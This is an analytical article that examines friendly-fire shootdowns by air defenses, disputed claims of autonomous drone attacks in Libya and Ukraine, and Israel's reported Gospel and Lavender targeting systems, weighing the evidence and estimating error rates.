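On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The pilots lost their satellite navigation and twice failed to land in fog. They had decided to turn back when explosions damaged the controls. They crossed the Caspian Sea, but the aircraft crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 29 survived.

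Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, described holes in the aircraft and foreign metal objects in the wreckage but did not name a weapon. Azerbaijani officials blamed a Pantsir, a truck-mounted Russian short-range air defense system with guns and missiles. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air defense missiles had exploded about ten meters from the airliner. He said they had been meant for a Ukrainian drone and also mentioned technical faults in the air defense system.

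Missiles of this type have a fuze that sets off the warhead near the target, so they normally destroy aircraft by exploding at about the ten-meter distance Putin described. He presented that distance as a sign that the missiles had not hit the aircraft directly. A missile guided toward a drone could pass close enough to an airliner to explode, but two such accidents in a row are less likely than a crew tracking the airliner by mistake. Russia has not published the radar recordings that could settle which happened.

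The Azerbaijani news outlet Minval published a letter in July 2025, supposedly from the Pantsir's commander. The writer said he could not see the target through the fog and that his superiors had ordered him by telephone to fire. Nobody has authenticated the letter. If it is real, a human gave the order, and the crew had only a radar track to rely on.

Civilian controllers had been talking to the pilots throughout both landing attempts, so Russian officials knew the airliner was there, but apparently they did not tell the missile crew. Jamming may have made matters worse, because airliners broadcast a position they calculate from satellite signals, and jamming meant to confuse drones can remove it. Russia's aviation agency said it had ordered aircraft out of the area, but the airliner was already there. Closing the airport earlier would have protected the passengers regardless of what the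 Pantsir crew saw.

### The Ukrainian F-16

Ukraine lost its first F-16 on 26 August 2024, a few weeks after the first jets arrived. The pilot, Oleksiy Mes, died while helping to defend against more than 200 Russian missiles and drones. The military said it had lost contact with the jet as it approached another target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down because of poor coordination between units. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the air force commander four days after the crash but did not give friendly fire as the reason.

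The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Without a published investigation, outsiders cannot know which mode the Patriot was in, what its crew saw, or whether it fired at the jet. Debris from a missile the pilot had just destroyed, or a flying error, could also have caused the crash.

Almost everything approaching Ukrainian cities in August 2024 was hostile, which made automatic fire easier to justify than in Iraq in 2003, when friendly flights greatly outnumbered missiles. But a fighter chasing a cruise missile flies close behind it, in the same direction and at a similar speed. Even a good radar can have trouble separating their tracks, and an interceptor aimed at the missile may home in on the jet instead.

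### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier. The two crew members watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarizes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

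The ship's crew believed that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. A jet coming in to land flies low toward the carrier, as such a missile does, though usually much more slowly. The ship had several systems that should have shown the difference, and most of them were in trouble:

- **IFF.** Old replies stayed on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that has replaced Mode 4, sometimes did not appear. The ship also failed to match replies to the tracks it shared with other units.
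- **Link 16.** This radio network lets ships and jets exchange their positions. It had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
- **Radar.** The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had problems too.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just taken over from another shift. The returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts, and some of the crew thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

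An automatic safeguard may have failed without anyone noticing. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay on the Station HYPO blog, says that the ship sends a Mode 5 query before every missile shot and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. If this is right, the safeguard works only when the ship receives and processes the reply, so a fault in the IFF would leave the ship free to fire, just as if an enemy aircraft had not replied. The essay is a weak source for how the weapon works, but its description fits the accident.

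The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it and had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. After the strikes, commanders reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. Then someone in the air radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer who monitors the fight, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

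The captain, Hodges, decided to fire, so the ship had a human in the loop. Investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. They thought he had enough other information to recognize the jets as friendly. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. The Navy relieved Hodges the following month but has not published the other disciplinary measures.

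The Navy's press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, which leaves out an important part of the cause. Officers told reporters the same day that the IFF fault involved software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the cruiser was the first of its class to complete a deep modernization, which included its air defenses.

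The crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data. On the Gettysburg, the data that would have identified the jets were missing or unreliable.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15Es crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. The same day, US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Central Command did not say what kind of air defenses were involved.

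Many people assumed that it meant ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, and used the case to warn about AI in weapons. It mentioned a different report by The Wall Street Journal but gave it less weight. No evidence has shown that AI was involved.

Three unnamed sources familiar with the first reports told the Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18, with a pilot aboard, had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The visible damage offers some support for this account. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* (2026) points out that one F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and that everyone survived. Small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind would explain this better than the heavier missiles of most ground systems, though TWZ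 does not rule those out. Heat-seeking missiles also give off no radar signal, so the American crews may have had no warning.

A video that appeared two days later seemed to show the F/A-18 attacking from close range. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) argues that the pilot could probably have recognized the American jet by sight if the video is genuine. That would make the shootdown harder to understand, and an equipment fault would explain much less of it.

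The pilot had reason to expect enemy jets. Qatar shot down two Iranian bombers the same week, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. In June, three men with their faces hidden told Iranian state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters, and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti jet to attack the F-15Es. Binnie (2026) reported their claim in *Iran conflict 2026* and called the F/A-18 account uncorroborated. The men had an interest in taking credit and could have learned about the F/A-18 from the news.

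The latest official description is no more specific than the first. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists three F-15Es "destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait" without identifying a shooter or a cause. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explains that the research service compiles its list from public sources and has no access to classified damage assessments, so the omission is not evidence against the F/A-18 account. Friendly fire is an official finding, while the piloted F/A-18 is the best-supported explanation of who fired. The pilot's reason for firing and the state of the jets' IFF are unknown.

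In a similar case on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected and survived. Iran first claimed to have shot it down and later blamed American fire. Two days after the crash, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" from then on (Cunningham, 2026, *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*). The assessment did not name the other aircraft or its weapon, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

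## The reported Kargu-2 attack in Libya and how such claims can be verified

In March 2021 a United Nations report suggested that drones had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya without needing a link to an operator. By June, news outlets around the world were asking whether a machine had killed a person without human control for the first time. The report does not establish this, because it identifies a weapon that may have been able to attack by itself but describes no attack in which it did. Later claims from Ukraine are more detailed, but outsiders have been able to check only parts of them.

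### What the Panel of Experts wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya monitors the arms embargo on the country. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) covers the 2020 fighting between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The government began an offensive on 27 March 2020. According to paragraph 63, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The report adds that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target.

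The wording leaves the most important points open:

- The word "or" means that the larger, remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out any given attack.
- A drone that does not require a link may still have one, with an operator watching and approving the attack.
- The Panel does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Paragraph 64 mentions "significant casualties", but in context these are losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defense systems.
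- No attack by a Kargu-2 has a date or place. The Panel lists 27 May 2020 as the day it identified the drone in Libya, two months after the offensive began, though many retellings date the attack to March.

The sentence about programming may not refer mainly to the Kargu-2. The Panel also lists the Israeli Harpy among the weapons that reached the government's side. The Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself, so it would fit both the description and the losses of Pantsirs. This is only a possible reading, but the report does not exclude it.

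The evidence is hard to assess because a single footnote covers the whole account of the fighting and doesn't show which source supports which sentence. The footnote cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and commentary on social media. Annex 30, on the Kargu-2, is one page of graphics. The Panel used such pages to document embargo breaches, which required showing only that Turkey had supplied the drone. Haftar's command had also stopped answering the Panel's letters, which made it harder to get evidence from the side under attack.

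The claim about programming may still be right. A confidential source could have seen the drones being prepared, which would be better evidence than a sales brochure, but readers cannot tell whether there was such a source.

### What the retellings added

The report attracted little attention until late May 2021, when David Hambling wrote about it in New Scientist and Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kallenborn's article was conditional. It said that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", this would probably be the first known case of its kind. An NPR story carried by WRVO (2021) repeated the condition and pointed out that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death. Other outlets changed the story in various ways:

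- Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed".
- CNET, as quoted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, dropped the uncrewed aircraft from inside its quotation of the Panel. This left the autonomous weapons as the only possible attackers.
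- Gizmodo Australia wrote that the drone had attacked "without its handlers' say-so", and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* had "without being instructed to" in its headline. Both phrases suggest a drone out of control, whereas the Panel had described weapons that somebody programmed to attack.
- The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks, as if the Panel had used the phrase to describe the attacks.
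- The website 4k-soft (2021) had the drone operating in "high effective autonomous mode". The Panel had written of a "highly effective combination" of weapons against the Pantsirs.
- Military Africa (2021) described a Kargu-2 diving onto one of Haftar's soldiers and killing him as he tried to retreat. Nothing in the Panel's account corresponds to this soldier.

The full story is true only if a Kargu-2 attacked, it had no link to an operator at the time, its software rather than a person picked the target, and somebody died. If each condition were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a retelling can go wrong by treating several reasonable guesses as facts.

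### The maker's claims and the experts' doubts

Before the controversy, STM had advertised capabilities for the Kargu-2 that it later denied. The company said the drone used "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" against fixed or moving targets, including people. The Independent reports that STM also said the drone selected and engaged targets by classifying objects and could work in swarms of 20.

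After the report, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator had to press a button to attack and could cancel until the last moment. In the version carried by EurAsian Times, he said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to distinguish humans, animals and vehicles. But making that distinction is a large part of choosing a target, so his denial depends on whether the software could attack without an operator pressing the button.

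İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, also denied an autonomous attack but conceded more about the technology. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he added that the Turkish side never attacked a target it could not identify with certainty and that people also controlled the navigation to the target. Demir was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, which may not have applied, since the Panel attributed the offensive to Libyan forces with Turkish advisers and did not specify who operated the Kargu-2s.

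STM's advertising and its denials both served its interests. Making drones sound advanced helps a company sell them, and saying that a human controls them helps it respond to an accusation of unlawful use.

Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn was more cautious, saying that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more skeptical, telling James Vincent of The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that it was not certain anyone had used it that way. McDonald also pointed out in a tweet that the fighting had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it harder to attribute casualties to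 any one weapon. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross, reproduces Vincent's article.

McDonald's doubts are better founded than the view that the report implies an autonomous attack, because the Panel's evidence for how the drone was operating is one sentence that cites no source of its own. Even Kallenborn's "we know the weapon can" relies heavily on STM's advertising. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the drone may simply have locked on to an object in its camera image and followed it, as a heat-seeking missile follows an engine.

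In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considers the search for a first robot killing misguided and asks instead whether the drone could recognize soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. This question would have been especially relevant in an attack on retreating troops. But to work out whose error caused a wrongful attack, investigators would still need to know whether a person or the software made the final decision.

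### How to verify an autonomous attack

Investigators can break the claim into five questions:

1. Which weapon was it? Wreckage, serial numbers and video can often answer this.
2. Could the software version on board select a target without an operator?
3. Was that function switched on during the flight?
4. Had a person already chosen the target, either before launch or before the link failed?
5. Did this weapon cause the deaths or damage?

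Public investigations usually answer the first question, sometimes the second, and then stop. The table lists the evidence that could answer the others.

| Evidence | Who is likely to have it | What it could show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission logs | The attacker, or whoever recovers an intact drone | The mode, and the moment the drone locked on | The explosion may destroy them, the holder may edit them, and a "target selected" entry may not show who selected it |
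| Software | The manufacturer, the attacker, or whoever recovers the computer | Which objects the drone recognizes and whether it needs approval to attack | It shows an ability, and another drone of the same type may run a different version |
| Radio records | Electronic warfare units on both sides | Whether the drone and an operator were in contact | The units may have missed a frequency, and a drone on a fiber-optic cable sends no radio signals |
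| Operators' testimony and orders | The attacker | Who chose the target and what the crew expected | Witnesses may boast, deny or misremember, and a crew may not understand its own software |
| Behavior under jamming | The defenders, or a laboratory with a captured drone | Whether the drone finds new targets after losing its link | It may have locked on earlier, and people tend to remember the hits and forget the misses |

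The attacker has most of the best evidence and the least reason to publish it. Wreckage, which the victims are more likely to have, says little about who chose the target. Let *A* mean that the software chose the target, *M* that a person did, and *E* a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

Kallenborn told Vincent that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If so, its wreckage is equally likely in both cases, and finding it does not change the odds that the software chose the target. Suppose investigators also find an authentic log with no operator commands after launch, and such a log is 20 times as likely if the software chose the target as if an operator did. Even odds would then become 20 to 1.

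### Homing on a target and choosing one

Many drones in Ukraine have automatic terminal guidance. The operator marks a target in the video, and the software then steers the drone toward it even if jamming cuts the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that machine vision had previously been used on a large scale only for this last stage. A person still chooses the target in such attacks, as operators did in picking the final targets when Ukrainian drones raided Russian airfields in June 2025.

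Losing the link does not show that a drone chose its target. It may be homing on something a person marked earlier, or flying to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. A test could tell these apart:

| How the drone finds its target | If the target vehicle drives off after the link fails | If no target is in view when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Preset coordinates | It hits the place where the vehicle was | It hits the coordinates |
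| Homing on a target a person chose | It follows the vehicle | It has nothing to follow |
| Software chooses the target | It may follow the vehicle or attack another | It searches for an object that matches its training |

The case with no target in view is the most useful, because a drone that then finds and attacks a vehicle cannot be homing on a target an operator chose earlier. Combat video rarely establishes whether a person or the software chose the target, since a box around a vehicle shows only that the software is tracking it.

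In March 2022, photographs of a crashed Russian KUB loitering munition in Kyiv prompted the same speculation as the Kargu-2 had. The KUB's manufacturer had advertised automatic target recognition, but the photographs could not show whether anyone had used it.

### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

A much more explicit claim came from the Ukrainian side on 10 June 2026, when Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. He said quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number of drones at ten and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Fully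 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

If the account is accurate, the software chose the targets, because people had set only the area. The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weaker. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones inspected the area afterward and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. But artillery or other drones on the front line could also have killed them. Video of the area from just before the test, or recordings from the autonomous drones' cameras, would help establish the cause, but the published accounts mention neither.

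The Panel in Libya had no named source willing to describe the mode, as Kokhanovskyy was. But Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people made the key decisions. His statement is compatible with a single test by others, but it suggests that the test was unusual.

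As in 2021, the claim soon became firmer without new evidence. Small Wars Journal kept the words "if confirmed", but OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. The entry's claim traces back to Kokhanovskyy, so it is not a second source.

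### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented claim so far concerns a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that the drone had been operating autonomously. They gave several kinds of evidence, which Meduza lists:

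- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- The data on one computer was unencrypted. It included terrain images for navigation and code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognize and attack.

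The missing antennas and radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio. But a drone flying to preset coordinates would be just as silent, and could use the same computer to compare the ground with its stored images. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts were its Jetson Orin, but this doesn't establish what software they ran. The code is therefore the most important evidence of whether the drones selected their own targets, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it.

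It is also unclear how much of this evidence came from the fatal drone. Officials showed reporters two wrecked Molniyas with Nvidia computers, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the computers in other Russian drones. If the drones came from one batch, they probably ran similar software, but this is an inference.

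According to the Ukrainian account, people and software shared the choice of target. Operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and the software was supposed to find a propane tank there in the last part of the flight. That goes beyond homing, because no operator had marked the tank. But it leaves the software much less choice than in Kokhanovskyy's account, where the drones could attack anything in an area.

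The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, without reaching a tank. The attack used autonomous targeting, if the experts are right, but the software had not targeted the three people who died. A simpler drone flying to the same gas station might have killed them too. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the deaths as having no human in the loop, leaving out that operators chose the gas station. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, more defensibly called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

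Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so outside experts could test this claim. They could copy the software from a recovered computer, show it pictures of gas stations with and without propane tanks, and check whether it steers toward a tank without an operator's command. A positive result would show that the recovered drone could do this. To connect the result to the three deaths, investigators would also have to show that the fatal drone carried the same software and that the software was switched on.

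## Reported AI target-generation systems in Israel's Gaza campaign

Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel then bombed the Gaza Strip faster than in any earlier campaign there. Two joint investigations by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call attributed part of that pace to software that recommended buildings and people to attack. These were decision-support systems, unlike the drones in the Ukrainian claims. People approved the strikes, but accounts differ on how much they checked the recommendations.

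The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. At least one knew target work from earlier campaigns and could describe only their understanding of current practice. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), is stronger in this respect because all six intelligence officers interviewed had served in the current war and worked with the software. All the sources are anonymous, and *‘Lavender’* identifies most of its sources by single letters.

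### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) writes in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* that it first used the tool in an operation in 2021. The tool combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group. Israeli intelligence includes satellite images, intercepted communications, captured documents and informants' reports. Elliott (2024) gives a plausible example in *Expedient or Reckless?* of how this could work. If many reports about one militant mention the same address, the software would suggest that address, which is likely to be the family home.

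Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that its AI-assisted target center produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, up from about 50 a year for Gaza in the past. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December 2023.

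These totals do not measure the Gospel's contribution. Half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the military called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 that the military bombed them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The military could identify high-rises without machine learning, and officers had probably approved some of the other targets before the war.

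### Lavender

Lavender rates people. According to the officers, it works as follows:

1. Intelligence staff give the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The program learns which features those people share.
3. It searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
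4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified positive-unlabeled learning as the program's probable method, based on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. An ordinary classifier learns from confirmed examples of both groups it has to tell apart. With this method, the program learns from confirmed militants and a much larger unlabeled population of civilians and unidentified militants, but has no confirmed civilians to learn from. The score therefore measures how closely someone resembles a known militant.

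A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians displaced by war also change phones and addresses often. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender uses these features.

The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's former phone. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said that the training data included some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the program would have treated similarity to civil defense workers as a sign that someone was a militant.

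In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that Lavender's results go to other systems that coordinate and schedule attacks.

### "Where's Daddy?"

A system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly located people marked as targets by tracking their phones, and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

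Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that phone location is too imprecise for this purpose, and that a phone may not be with its owner. The officer Abraham calls B. said that militants often gave their phones to a son, a brother or someone else, and that the military then bombed that person at home.

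### Two accounts of the same process

The IDF's account comes from its 2024 article, updated in October 2026, and from its reply to the Guardian, which had early access to the Lavender investigation.

| Matter | Officers interviewed by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores almost everyone in Gaza | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| The output | Up to 37,000 suspected militants (four officers) | Not a list of people eligible for attack |
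| Human review | A check that the target was male, taking about 20 seconds (B.'s figure) | An independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Civilian deaths allowed | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant (two officers) | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Weapons | Unguided bombs for junior militants (three officers) | A suitable munition for each target, and guided ones in a clear majority of strikes |

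Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both accounts can be largely true, because the military describes how the tools and procedures are supposed to work and the officers describe how people used them. This explanation is persuasive for most of the points in the table. The military's article is mainly about what its regulations require, which is weak evidence of what a crew did on a busy night in October 2023.

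The military told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that ranked people by their likeness to known ones. The denial could be accurate if the military had stopped using that tool or if Lavender is a different one, but the military has not addressed either possibility. The claim that Lavender is only a database does not rule out its use in targeting. UPI (2024) pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

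The officers also disagree about dates, which weakens their account. Several said the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. A third said that tracking expanded to everyone on the list a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. They may have worked in different units and seen different parts of the campaign, but the period in which officers bombed from Lavender's list with almost no review could have lasted many weeks or only a few days.

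Elliott also argues that the military's lawyers could not have reviewed targets properly at the pace of the first days, about 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten lawyers were on duty, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target, a short time for a decision to bomb a home but far longer than 20 seconds. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that a lawyer does not have to review every file and that Elliott had put too much trust in unnamed sources.

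### What a 10 percent error rate would mean

The officers said the military approved Lavender's lists after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. Across 37,000 names, the remaining 10 percent would be

$$37{,}000 \times 0.10 = 3{,}700 \text{ people}$$

This is a share of the people Lavender marked, not of everyone it searched. The 3,700 people equal about 0.16 percent of Gaza's other residents, close to the higher of SKYNET's two false-alarm rates. Lavender's list could still have been far more accurate than SKYNET's, because the base rate was much higher.

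If the sample contained 400 names, the true error rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 percent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people. Three other problems could change the result much more than sampling error.

**Who counts as a militant.** The sample reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police and rescue workers. Suppose that the checkers found an error rate *e*, and that a share *c* of the names they accepted had no military role. The share of civilians on the list is then

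$$e + (1-e)\,c$$

With *e* at 10 percent and *c* at a hypothetical 20 percent, the result is 28 percent, or 10,360 people. The totals give some reason to suspect a loose definition. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members could account for the difference, but only if the program had found a very high share of both groups.

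The list's error rate depends on where the threshold is set. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the system began to flag police and civil defense workers. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people score above a strict threshold, and 10 percent of them are misidentified. A looser threshold adds 27,000 people, of whom 30 percent are misidentified. The list then contains 9,100 errors, or 25 percent, even if a test at the strict threshold had accurately measured 10 percent. The figure of 37,000 was the system's peak, so it probably reflects a loose threshold. It is unclear which threshold the checkers tested.

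Nobody has published how the staff checked Lavender's results. If they relied on the same intercepted data as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. They also tested names, so they would have counted a correct name as a success even if the militant had given the linked phone to his brother.

Checking that the target was male could screen out only women. If half of the 3,700 had been women, the check would still have missed 1,850 men. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there is no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

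The military did not attack everyone on the list, so none of these totals is a death count. The Lieber Institute writes that the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

### Software errors and policy choices

A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose that the military bombs 100 such houses and the program is wrong about ten of them:

| | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
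|---|---|---|
| Program wrong about 10 percent | 90 | 1,010 |
| Program never wrong, so 90 houses bombed | 90 | 900 |

In this example, a perfect program would prevent 110 of the 1,010 civilian deaths. The other 900 would result from the decision to attack junior militants at home and accept ten civilian deaths for each. According to the officers, the military had previously reserved attacks on homes for senior commanders and had allowed no civilian deaths when attacking low-ranking militants. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, said the American limit on civilian deaths when attacking a low-level commander was typically zero.

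The military's choice of bombs was also a matter of policy. C. said the military did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people, so it destroyed whole houses with unguided ones. The IDF replied that aircraft computers make unguided bombs precise, which may be true, but a bomb that hits the intended house still kills the people inside.

The reviews were short partly by choice, since 100 analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about eight working days. Ten minutes is much less than the old procedure took, but 30 times as long as B. said he spent.

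Errors in software or data could also cause deaths. Abraham reports that an automated program miscounted the civilians in each house, and that targets were sometimes not at home when the bombs fell. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be military planning data in the code of an Israeli evacuation website. The population figures in the data matched a census about ten years old. The group could not confirm how the military used the data, but old figures would be a poor guide to who was in a house after most of the population had fled.

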